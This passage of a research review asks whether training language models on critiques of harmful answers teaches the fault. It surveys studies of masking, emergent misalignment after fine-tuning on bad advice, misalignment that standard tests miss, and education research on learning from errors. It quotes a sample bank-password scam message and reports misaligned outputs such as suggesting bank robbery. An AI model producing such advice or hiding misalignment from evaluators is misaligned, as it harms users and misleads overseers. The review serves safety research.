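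The researchers do not claim the models were inspecting themselves. Training may have given a model a harmful persona that describes itself as harmful, and the experiment can't distinguish this from real self-knowledge. The models' self-ratings also depended on how the question was asked, and the models had no reason to hide anything. In the two smaller models, harmful behavior often stayed elevated after the self-ratings dropped.

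In this experiment, changing the models' answers changed how they rated themselves. Critique training depends on the reverse effect, but the experiment did not test whether changing the ratings would change the answers. While the models were misaligned, they could describe themselves as harmful and still give harmful advice.

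## When training on criticized examples teaches the fault

Critique training could make a model worse if the loss on the harmful answers isn't masked, because the model would also learn to write the answers it criticizes. Teachers similarly worry that students will learn the mistakes they are shown.

Chen and colleagues masked the harmful answers in mistake analysis, so their results don't show what would happen without masking. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on toxic text, bad advice and labeled examples of misconduct.

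### What the model learns to reproduce

The table shows a critique example built on the fake bank message, and which parts of it the model learns to write.

| Part of the example | Harmful answer masked | Whole document trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a text that gets an elderly woman to reveal her bank password | reads only | learns to write |
| "Your account closes tonight. Reply with your password to keep it open." | reads only | learns to write |
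| "This message impersonates a bank and invents a deadline to stop her from checking." | learns to write | learns to write |

Leaving the request aside, and writing y for the harmful answer, the loss on the whole document is

−log p(y|x) − log p(c|x,y).

The part with c is the critique objective C from the first section. The part with y is the loss a developer would use to train a model to write scams. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a critique that comes after the harmful answer doesn't change the part with y. Training on the critique can counteract what the model learns from the answer only indirectly, through shared parameters. If a label such as "fraudulent message" comes before the answer, the loss on the answer becomes −log p(y|x, label), and the model could in principle learn to write scams only after the label.

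Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested how well masking works. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about four billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents with toxic content. In the masked version, the toxic sentences stayed in the input, but the model was trained to predict only the rest of the text. The toxic sentences were not labeled or criticized.

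Training on everything made the model's output considerably more toxic, and masking prevented most of this increase. Masking also didn't make the model worse at recognizing toxicity, since a simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated toxic comments from harmless ones better after masked training than after full training. Even with masking, output toxicity rose a little as the team added more toxic text, perhaps through the drift described in the first section.

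In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then named an author in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after training without masking. It answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% without masking and 3.5% before fine-tuning, so a model can evidently learn a good deal from text without learning to write it.

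### Narrow bad advice and broad misconduct

Without masking, the model may learn more than the particular faults in the data, because training on narrow faults can cause broad misconduct, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions.

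Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any one of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

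The OpenAI team thinks a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes the advice easier to predict, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. The team found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

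The team also mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% were wrong. The internal feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the tests detected no misconduct at that level. If Chen and colleagues had not masked the harmful answers in mistake analysis, these would have made up about 14% of the answers the model learned to write. That is below both thresholds, but the feature's increased activity at 5% suggests that it would not have been clearly safe.

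The model trained on insecure code recovered quickly when the team fine-tuned it on secure code. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after 35 steps of four examples each, though according to the paper's summary, full recovery took 200 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

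However, standard tests can miss misalignment that remains. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Retraining on harmless conversations worked much better, and after 10,000 of them the rate with the Python format was only 0.41%.

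### Deleting bad answers or correcting them

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deleting bad answers from a training set with correcting them. The base dataset contained 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations. Epifano either removed a random selection of the bad examples or had another model write correct answers to the same questions. All versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained for the same number of steps. With the dataset unchanged, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned.

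| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance. At 25% it is 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). The interval is wide because Epifano trained each version only three times. Correction also beat deletion with a Gemma model and with bad financial advice.

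Deletion probably did so little because plenty of bad advice remained. Even after Epifano deleted half of it, a third of the examples were still bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount is enough to cause misalignment. When they trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or 295, caused about as much misalignment as the full set. Deleting a random 20% barely changed the rate, and deleting the 20% they estimated to be most influential lowered it only to about 40%.

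Correcting bad answers leaves a smaller proportion of them in the dataset than deleting the same number, because the dataset stays at full size. To control for this, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. The misalignment rate was 23.1%, roughly midway between the rates for deletion and correction. Part of the benefit of correction therefore comes from adding good medical answers, whichever questions they answer. Correcting the answers to the original questions seems to help further, but this was clear in only one of two sets of training runs. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their errors brought no improvement.

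Training on corrected answers also reduced misalignment in a model that had already been trained on the bad advice. After 107 more training steps, the misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4% with corrected answers, 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions and 14.9% with ordinary conversations. Epifano did not test any of these models on prompts that resemble the training data, where they might still have given misaligned answers.

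A corrected answer is a demonstration. Epifano did not test the third option of keeping the bad answer, masking it, and training on an explanation of what is wrong with it.

### Labels, warnings and commentary

Another option is to train on the harmful text but mark it as harmful. For comparison, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested documents in which the harmful choices were neither masked nor criticized. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and, in one version, added invented articles and stories in which AIs choose a harmful action, making up about 1% of the data. The share of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents and stayed at 40% on others. Documents about AIs that behave well lowered the rate on matching questions to 9%, while removing most discussion of AI lowered it only to 31%.

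The damage did not last through chat training. After it, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model given the same training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Pretraining on stories about AI misconduct therefore seems much less dangerous than fine-tuning on a few hundred bad answers.

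In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a special warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages, so warnings came before some of the harmful words and after others. They do not describe any masking. They measured how often attacks got a harmful answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter model after further fine-tuning on mathematics had weakened its safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
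|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With lessons about why content is harmful added | 20.0% |

The full system, which was also trained with the tags, reached 8.4%. But it used the tags to steer the model away from harmful text during answering too, so we can't tell how much the training alone helped. The lessons are closer to critiques. They explain the harm in articles rather than alongside a harmful answer, so there is less harmful text to imitate. They appeared to add 5.1 points to the gain from the refusals, but the team did not test the lessons alone.

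A reassuring label can also come before the bad text. In one of Betley and colleagues' original datasets, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The model trained on the code without masking and showed almost no broad misalignment. The request may have given an innocent explanation for the code, so that training did not teach the model to imitate a malicious character. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and put the test questions inside a similar classroom request, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

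*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of unmasked critiques. The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of documents with a label before the harmful answer and a critical note after it, and did not mask the harmful answers. In one document, the AI is labeled as being in a special "quarantine" mode in which it deviates from safety rules. A user describes jaw pain and heaviness in the left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. According to the note, this downplays a possible heart attack, and the AI would normally send the user to emergency services.

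After ordinary chat training, the model gave risky advice in 0% of tests and was misaligned in 2% of broader tests. Training on a huge number of harmful answers had apparently done little harm, which is encouraging for critique data. But the experiment doesn't show what protected the model. It could have been the label, the note, the mention of the right advice or the 200,000 ordinary conversations that followed. The team didn't train a model on the same answers without the label and note for comparison.

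The documents prepared the model for a later stage, in which the team fine-tuned it on risky advice and told it that it was in quarantine mode. When tested without that instruction, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. In a separate series of runs, the rate was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that with so many examples, the misconduct may become more prominent to the model than the condition attached to it.

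The special label also did not fully confine the risky advice. Telling the model that it was in "simulation mode", without using the label, raised risky advice from 21% to 43%. In related reinforcement learning experiments, prompts that negated the training instruction often still brought out misconduct, though this varied widely between runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to adopt Hitler's persona under the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Telling these models never to adopt one also brought back the persona in a substantial share of answers. In both sets of experiments, models responded to the wording of an instruction even when its meaning was reversed. If models treat critiques the same way, "never write a message like this" could prompt them to write one, but neither team tested critiques.

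### Constructing critique data safely

The safest choice is to mask the whole harmful answer, because masking only part of it can fail. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) tested partial masking on bad medical advice. They measured how much fine-tuning had raised each token's probability, then masked the 40% of tokens with the largest increases and trained a new one-billion-parameter Llama model. Misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4%, but only to 8.0% when a random 40% of tokens were masked. A small Qwen model gave similar results. The exact figures are uncertain because they trained each version only once and the targeted mask also removed more of the total loss than the random one.

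In the Llama model, the tokens that mattered most were often expressions of unwarranted confidence, such as "completely" and "perfectly", rather than medical terms. This could be a problem when critiques quote the answer. For example, a critique might repeat the line "Your account closes tonight", which would stay in the loss even if the answer were masked. Developers could mask quotations too, or ask critics to paraphrase, but none of these studies measured whether quotations in critiques do harm.

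Where masking is impossible, as when critiques appear in ordinary pretraining documents, it may help to put a label before the harmful answer as well as a critique after it, because the model learns to predict the answer from the text that precedes it. The experiments with classroom requests and quarantine mode support labeling first, although neither compared the two positions. Epifano's results suggest that adding correct answers to the same or similar questions would also help, but the model would then be learning from demonstrations as well as critiques.

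Developers should also test the finished model with prompts that resemble the critique data, such as a request to write an answer for someone else to review. A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation might still produce the fault in that setting. The most useful missing experiment would be to train three copies of one chat model. The first two would train on the same critiques, with the harmful answers masked for the first and unmasked for the second. The third would train on the unmasked answers without critiques. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether criticism after a bad answer offers any protection.

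## Students who explain correct and incorrect examples

Developers can mask a harmful answer, but students who explain what is wrong with a solution have to read it and may remember some of it. Education researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on what students learn from correct and incorrect finished solutions. Most end with problems that the students solve themselves, so they measure whether explaining answers helps people produce better ones.

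A student may learn a method from three examples and forget it within a month, while a language model usually needs far more examples but forgets nothing until someone trains it again. The student experiments are therefore a better guide to what helps or hinders transfer than to how much transfer to expect in a model.

### From worked examples to explained errors

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution, much like a demonstration in a model's training data. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared worked examples with ordinary practice in algebra. One group of students alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem, while another solved all the problems without examples. The first group finished practicing much sooner and later solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer mistakes. The first group had no advantage on problems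 with a different structure.

Worked examples are usually thought to help because beginners searching for a solution have little attention left for learning the method. Critics suggested that the examples look good only when compared with unsupported practice. In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues therefore added examples to a computer tutor that already supported students as they solved problems. Students with the examples needed less time to reach a similar level of skill.

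Some students learn much more than others from the same examples. In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) had college students study part of a physics textbook, talk aloud while reading worked examples in mechanics, and then solve problems. The students who solved the problems well had explained the examples to themselves in detail, working out when each step applied and what it achieved. According to *Learning from examples via self explanations*, students learned more when their explanations were accurate and complete.

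The study had only eight students and could not show that explaining caused the learning, because students who already understand mechanics may find it easier to explain the examples. To test whether explaining helps, researchers had to prompt some students to explain and not prompt others.

*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) describes a 1995 experiment by Robert Siegler with five-year-olds. One group tried each problem and then explained the correct answer. Another explained its own answer before learning whether it was right, and a third explained nothing. Children who explained correct answers went on to solve substantially more problems than those who explained their own, who did no better than the children who explained nothing. The children who explained their own answers were often justifying mistakes.

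An experiment Siegler reported in 2002 comes closer to critique training. Children solved equations such as 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __. Many children take the equals sign to mean "work out the total", so they answer 15 or 20 instead of 10. In the experiment, some children explained only why correct answers were correct, and others also explained why incorrect answers were incorrect. The second group was better at solving new kinds of problems.

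Mistake analysis has a similar design, because it used critiques in addition to safe demonstrations. Siegler's result is evidence that explaining errors can add to what people learn from correct answers, but not that explaining errors is enough on its own.

*The effect of worked examples on student learning* describes two theories of why explaining errors might help. In Stellan Ohlsson's theory, explaining errors draws attention to the features of a problem that make a method fail, such as the extra 5 after the equals sign in the equation above. In Siegler's theory, a child knows several competing methods, and explaining why one of them fails makes the child less likely to choose it next time.

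### The pooled evidence

Researchers usually report the results of such experiments as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means the average student in the higher-scoring group outscores 69% of the other group.

A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments. Bisra and colleagues (2018) conducted one on prompts to self-explain, such as asking why a step is correct, in subjects from mathematics to social science. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (Clearing House Unterricht, 2023), a research summary for teachers, breaks down their results by type of study. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues analyzed prompts in mathematics alone. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics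 Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of worked examples. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled studies of erroneous examples, which are worked examples that contain a deliberate mistake.

| Meta-analysis | What students did | Compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
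| Bisra and colleagues | Explained material when prompted | Learning without prompts | 0.55 (69 effects) |
| Rittle-Johnson and colleagues | Explained mathematics when prompted | Learning without prompts | 0.28 to 0.46 on immediate tests |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Studied worked examples in mathematics | Usually solving the problems themselves | 0.48 (181 effects) |
| Alemdag and colleagues | Studied erroneous examples | Correct examples or solving problems | 0.136 (177 effects) |

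The last row is the most relevant to critique training, and its effect is by far the smallest. The average student who studied erroneous examples outscored about 55% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit may be even smaller when the comparison group studied only correct examples. Some studies compared erroneous examples with problem solving instead. If worked examples generally beat problem solving, that was an easier comparison, and those studies may account for much of the 0.136 effect.

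Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones. This also suggests that incorrect examples add little for most students, although it compares different studies rather than groups in the same experiment.

Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples worked better when students were either prompted to explain the error or given an explanation of it. Similarly, the models that Zhang and colleagues trained gained much more from full critiques than from verdicts alone.

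Bisra and colleagues' results include a category close to critique, in which students gave reasons for someone else's choice or decision. The effect was 0.43 across eight studies, almost the same as the 0.42 for justifying their own. Prompts to explain a concept had a larger effect, 0.87. Prompts that asked students to explain their own planning or performance had an effect of only 0.19, which was not statistically significant, but there were only three such studies. Nobody assigned the types of prompt at random across the full set of studies.

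Having students write an explanation may also work better than having them choose one. Open questions had an effect of 0.56, compared with 0.24 for multiple-choice prompts, but only two studies used multiple choice. In mathematics, however, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger gains in understanding when students chose an explanation from a list or filled in a partly written one than when they explained without such help. Students often write poor explanations on their own, while a list includes a good one they can choose.

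### Do prompts help or hurt?

The first and third rows of the table seem to conflict. Bisra and colleagues found that prompts helped students learn, while Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had smaller effects in studies that added prompts.

A typical experiment in the first analysis gave two groups the same task and prompted only one, so the difference between them is the effect of the prompts. Barbieri and colleagues instead compared one set of studies with another. Suppose examples without prompts beat ordinary practice by 0.6 in some studies, and examples with prompts beat it by 0.3 in others. Adding prompts in the first set could still have helped, because the two sets may have differed in their topics, tests or students.

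One likely difference is the use of incorrect examples, which often come with prompts. *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical students, describes an incorrect example as containing prompts or hints. Studies with incorrect examples also had smaller effects, so the incorrect examples could account for some of the apparent harm from prompts, or vice versa.

The most direct evidence comes from the eight studies in Bisra and colleagues' analysis that added prompts to worked examples. Their average effect was 0.36, which is smaller than the overall 0.55 but still positive, so prompts do not generally make worked examples less effective.

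Prompts to explain can lower scores in some cases, though. In a 1998 experiment, elementary school children who were prompted to explain solutions to word problems scored 0.19 to 0.72 standard deviations lower than children without prompts, depending on the measure. Prompts also direct attention toward some things and away from others. In a 2009 study of high school students learning probability, prompts about the underlying principles raised scores for understanding by 0.84 standard deviations but lowered scores for carrying out the procedure by 0.21. A similar trade-off could help explain the result from Barbieri and colleagues if their studies mostly tested whether students could get the right answer.

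Prompted students may also learn more because they spend longer on the material. In one probability experiment, students with prompts spent about 75 minutes and students without them spent 45. Across the studies Bisra and colleagues collected, the effect was 0.72 where the prompted group took longer and 0.41 where both groups took the same time. The difference was not statistically significant, but only five studies had confirmed equal times, and 47 did not report a comparison. The safety and mathematics experiments on models have a similar problem when critiques are longer than the demonstrations they are compared with.

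The benefits also seem to fade. On mathematics tests given a week to a month later, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found an effect of 0.13 on familiar procedures and −0.05 on understanding, neither distinguishable from zero. Only the effect on new kinds of problems lasted, at 0.32. Few of the experiments took place in ordinary classrooms, where students may put less effort into their explanations than when a researcher is watching.

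### When students already understand the concept

Bethany Rittle-Johnson's experiments suggest why the same prompts can help in one lesson and do nothing in another. Children saw a correct answer and a common incorrect answer to equations like Siegler's, then explained why the first was right and the second was wrong.

In a 2006 experiment, some children first learned a procedure for solving the equations but not why it worked, and others tried to invent their own. In a 2009 experiment with Percival Matthews, all the children first learned what the equals sign means. The table shows the effect of adding prompts in each experiment.

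| What children were tested on | 2006, same day | 2006, later | 2009, same day | 2009, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| Understanding of the concept | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| New kinds of problems | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.02 | −0.17 |

In the 2006 experiment, explaining right and wrong answers made the children better at solving equations, and they still had much of the gain two weeks later. Explaining did not improve their understanding of the concept. Many of their explanations only described a procedure, and few said why it was correct. So explaining can improve what people do even when their explanations are shallow.

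After the lesson on the equals sign, prompts to explain had almost no effect on the same day. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues think the lesson had already taught the children what they would otherwise have worked out by explaining. A second experiment of this kind also found no benefit.

Extra practice from explaining may account for some of the 2006 gain, because the control group did not spend the same amount of time on the task. A 2013 experiment by the same research group compared explaining with solving additional problems. Children who explained still tended to do better on new kinds of problems, but the advantage was modest and appeared on only some parts of the test.

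If explaining helps children mainly by supplying a missing concept, critiques may add little for chat models that already know a good deal about harm. But a model may fail to use what it knows, as many of the agents in the previous sections did, and the experiments with children did not test for that problem.

### Finding the error or being shown it

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl studied prior knowledge more directly in 2007. University students used worked examples to learn to solve probability problems. One group saw only correct solutions. The other two saw both correct and incorrect solutions, with the errors highlighted for only one of these groups. Half the students in each group also received prompts to write explanations.

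Mixing correct and incorrect solutions helped students who already knew more about probability, particularly on problems unlike those they had studied. Students who knew less did better with correct solutions only. When they did see incorrect solutions, highlighting the errors helped them, but it made little difference to the more knowledgeable students.

An incorrect example might give the chance of rolling two sixes as 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. A student who knows that the probabilities should be multiplied will notice the mistake and can explain it. A student who doesn't know this may study the solution carefully and learn to add them. Highlighting the plus sign as the error prevents that, although the student still has to work out why adding is wrong.

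Große and Renkl replicated the main finding in a second experiment, in which students talked aloud as they studied. Incorrect solutions led students to give new and useful kinds of explanations, but fewer that connected a step to a principle of probability. Connecting steps to principles is especially valuable for learning, so the errors had a drawback even when students dealt with them well. The written prompts had little effect; for the first experiment, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues calculate effects of 0.05 and −0.21 on two measures.

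*Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* reports that most students of average ability read the question and went straight to the proposed solution, which easily led them astray, while most high-ability students first tried to write their own solution. The high-ability students could therefore practice solving problems, even though the task only required them to find errors. A language model rewarded for correct verdicts about mathematics may also check solutions by solving the problems itself.

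In other studies, by contrast, incorrect examples helped weaker students most. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues cite experiments in algebra classes where assignments with both correct and incorrect examples were especially effective for students with little prior knowledge. Julie Booth and colleagues found in 2013 that students who explained incorrect algebra examples understood the concepts better than students who explained only correct ones.

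The two patterns may be compatible. In the algebra studies, students knew which examples were incorrect, so they did not have to find the errors on their own. The errors were also common ones that weaker students were likely to make. A strong student who never makes a particular mistake gains little from an explanation of why it is wrong. According to UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning*, a university's summary of a 2025 review of 40 studies, the benefit depends on the learner's prior knowledge, the difficulty of the task and the support given with the errors.

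The hint in mistake analysis gave Alpaca similar support, and the method worked better when the final training prompt omitted it. Researchers could test a similar sequence with students by marking errors at first and later leaving them unmarked.

### Decimals, on the day and a week later

*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) compared critique with practice for learning decimals, which many children misread in predictable ways. For instance, a child might think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7.

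In one study, 208 middle school students worked with a computer tutor. One group saw mistakes by a fictional student and had to identify, explain and correct them. The other group solved equivalent problems and received feedback on their answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test right after the lessons. A week later, the group that had critiqued mistakes scored higher, with an effect size of 0.62.

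That effect is much larger than the average for erroneous examples. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* reports that it also held for students of different abilities, and that these students judged their own test performance more accurately but enjoyed the lessons less. *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, a later analysis of students working on decimals, associates erroneous examples with more confusion and frustration but better scores on the delayed test.

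The experiment does not show that critique alone improves performance. The students who saw errors also corrected them, so they produced correct answers as well as explanations. They may also have benefited from explaining anything at all, since the control group solved problems without explaining them. A group that explained correct solutions would have shown whether the errors mattered.

In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade students learning about decimals to compare either a correct example with an incorrect one or two correct examples. Comparing with an incorrect example helped students learn correct procedures and remember key concepts. These students also discussed correct concepts more often in their explanations, so the errors seem to have drawn their attention to those concepts.

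A larger study did not reproduce the result. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin's later dissertation, 342 students studied examples with a partner in their mathematics class for about two hours. Some compared incorrect and correct examples side by side, some studied them one after the other, and some saw only correct examples. The three groups did not differ overall in understanding, procedures or the number of errors that reflected misconceptions. Among students who started with few misconceptions, those who compared examples side by side did worse on procedures than those who saw them one at a time. After the lessons, around 36% of all students were still highly confident when they made errors.

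*Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and Vorobeva, 2020), a study of fractions, was similarly disappointing. It compared a computer tutor that used erroneous examples with one that gave students problems to solve. Students improved with both, but neither was significantly better. Among students who started with little knowledge, raw scores rose more with erroneous examples, but that difference could be due to chance.

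A model's parameters do not change between the end of training and a test a week later, so the decimal experiment with 208 students gives little reason to think that tests of AI models are missing slow but lasting learning from critique. The closest equivalent of a delay would be further training on something else, which might weaken one kind of learning more than another. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also pooled delayed tests of explanation prompts and found that most benefits had shrunk rather than grown.

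Learning how to explain errors may help the benefits of studying them last. In *Learning from errors?*, Chinese medical students studied erroneous examples in statistics, and 47 of them were also trained to explain the errors. Between the mid-term and final exams, the trained students' average fell from 78.0 to 77.5, while the average of the 44 untrained students fell from 74.3 to 72.5. Because both groups studied errors, the difference relates to the quality of their explanations, not to whether errors teach better than correct examples.

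### Wrong answers that stick

Psychologists such as B. F. Skinner and Albert Bandura argued that learners should avoid errors. One reason to avoid them is that people may repeat them. Memory experiments show that even reading a wrong answer can lead people to repeat it. In Larry Jacoby and Ann Hollingshead's 1990 study, *Reading Student Essays May Be Hazardous to Your Spelling*, people who had read misspelled words later spelled those words less accurately.

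Henry Roediger and Elizabeth Marsh found a similar effect with factual questions in 2005. Students took a multiple-choice test without learning which of their answers were right. Later they answered questions on the same facts with no options to choose from. Taking the multiple-choice test led them to give more correct answers, but also to give more of the wrong options as answers. This increase in wrong answers was larger when they had seen more wrong options.

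Neither experiment involved critique. No one explained to the readers what was wrong with the spellings, and nothing marked the wrong options as wrong. In this respect, the experiments resemble training a model on faulty text without masking or labels. The students in Roediger and Marsh's study may also have already believed the wrong options they chose, in which case the test reinforced mistakes instead of creating them.

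Without correction, people who make a mistake on a test rarely give the right answer when they take it again. In 2008, Andrew Butler and Roediger found that students later gave fewer wrong options if they were told the right answers after a multiple-choice test.

Lessons with erroneous examples normally include this protection, because students learn that the solution is wrong and usually see or produce the right one. That probably explains why the average effect of such lessons is slightly positive rather than negative. But the average doesn't rule out harm to some students. In Große and Renkl's study, students who knew little about probability learned less when the examples included errors, and they did worst when the errors weren't marked.

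This evidence gives limited reassurance to developers who want to put criticized answers in training data. A student who reads "this is wrong because" can reinterpret the solution they have just seen, but criticism after an unmasked answer doesn't directly change what a language model learns from that answer, as the previous section explained.

### Learning from one's own errors

The erroneous examples so far all contained other people's mistakes, but in error management training, trainees make their own. They receive basic information about some software, then work on difficult tasks with little guidance, which almost guarantees that they will make mistakes. The trainer encourages them with statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and leaves them to work out how to recover.

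Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. Most compared training that encouraged errors with step-by-step instructions that prevented them, with practice that did not encourage them, or with both. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, but it was only 0.20 on tasks similar to those in training and rose to 0.80 on tasks that required a new solution. An effect of 0.80 means that the average person trained to make errors outscored about 79% of the comparison group.

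This effect is far larger than the 0.136 for erroneous examples, but the difference doesn't measure the advantage of learning from one's own errors over other people's, because error management training also involves exploring the software and practicing difficult tasks. When the comparison group also explored and lacked only the encouragement to make errors, the training's advantage fell to 0.19. The participants were mostly university students learning software, and all the studies used computer tasks.

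The software also showed trainees the results of their actions. If someone inserts a table in the wrong place, the mistake is visible on the screen. The average effect was 0.56 for tasks with clear feedback and indistinguishable from zero for tasks with unclear feedback. In one study of searching electronic databases, where it is hard to tell whether a search has missed something, people who followed step-by-step guidance did about three quarters of a standard deviation better than those who had error management training.

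Feedback also explains why making errors can help here, even though Siegler's five-year-olds gained nothing from explaining their own answers. They explained them before they knew whether they were right. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia similarly conclude in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning* that making errors can improve learning when corrective feedback follows. How much people need that feedback depends on what they already know. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) cite a study in which feedback helped statistics students who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable students did just as well without it.

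It is still unclear whether the errors have to be the learner's own. Students who try and fail to solve a problem before a lesson often understand more of the lesson than students who start with the lesson. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021) point out in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* that there was no conclusive evidence that students had to make the attempt themselves, since watching someone else might prepare them equally well. The evidence from language models is also mixed, as using a model's own errors worked better than using errors from other sources for safety but not for mathematics.

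Keith and Frese left out three studies that did not fit their definition of error management training. One of these, on firefighters, used other people's errors. Some trainees read accounts of fires in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, and others read accounts in which everything went well. Given new scenarios, the trainees who had read about mistakes identified more problems with how the crews had fought the fires, but the test did not have them make the decisions themselves.

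## Reviewers, programmers and ethics students: does judging improve doing?

The students in those lessons usually corrected errors or studied right answers as well as explaining what was wrong. Other experiments are closer to critique training because people practiced on finished programs or essays and then wrote their own. Studies of ethics students and ethics professors examine whether practice at moral judgment changes conduct.

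### Reading code and writing code

The psychologist John Anderson's theory of skill predicts that practice at judging will do little to improve producing. *Implications of the ACT-R Learning Theory* (Anderson and Schunn, 2000) explains that the theory separates facts a person can report, such as 3 + 4 = 7, from rules for doing things, which link a condition to an action. A child adding a column of numbers uses a rule that looks up the fact and writes down the result.

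A rule for using a fact works in only one direction. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, give the example of "car", a LISP function that returns the first element of a list. To evaluate code that uses "car", a programmer needs a rule such as "if the goal is to find the value of car applied to a list, the answer is the list's first element". To write such code, the programmer needs a different rule: "if the goal is to get the first element of a list, use car". Both rules depend on the same fact, but practice strengthens only the rule that the programmer uses. Psychologists call this the use specificity of knowledge.

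In an experiment by McKendree and Anderson, people spent four days working out the results of LISP expressions. Their accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and their average time fell from 18.2 to 10.0 seconds. At the end of the first and fourth days, they also wrote expressions that produced a given result. Their writing accuracy rose only from 71% to 74%. Anderson concluded that there was little transfer, but the first writing test came after a full day of practice at working out results, so the 71% already included any benefit from that day.

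Neves and Anderson studied a task closer to criticism than evaluating an expression, which means working out what the expression does. They had people practice giving the reason for each step of a finished logical proof. After ten days, the participants were hardly better at constructing proofs, but there were very few of them, and Neves and Anderson assessed their proofs informally.

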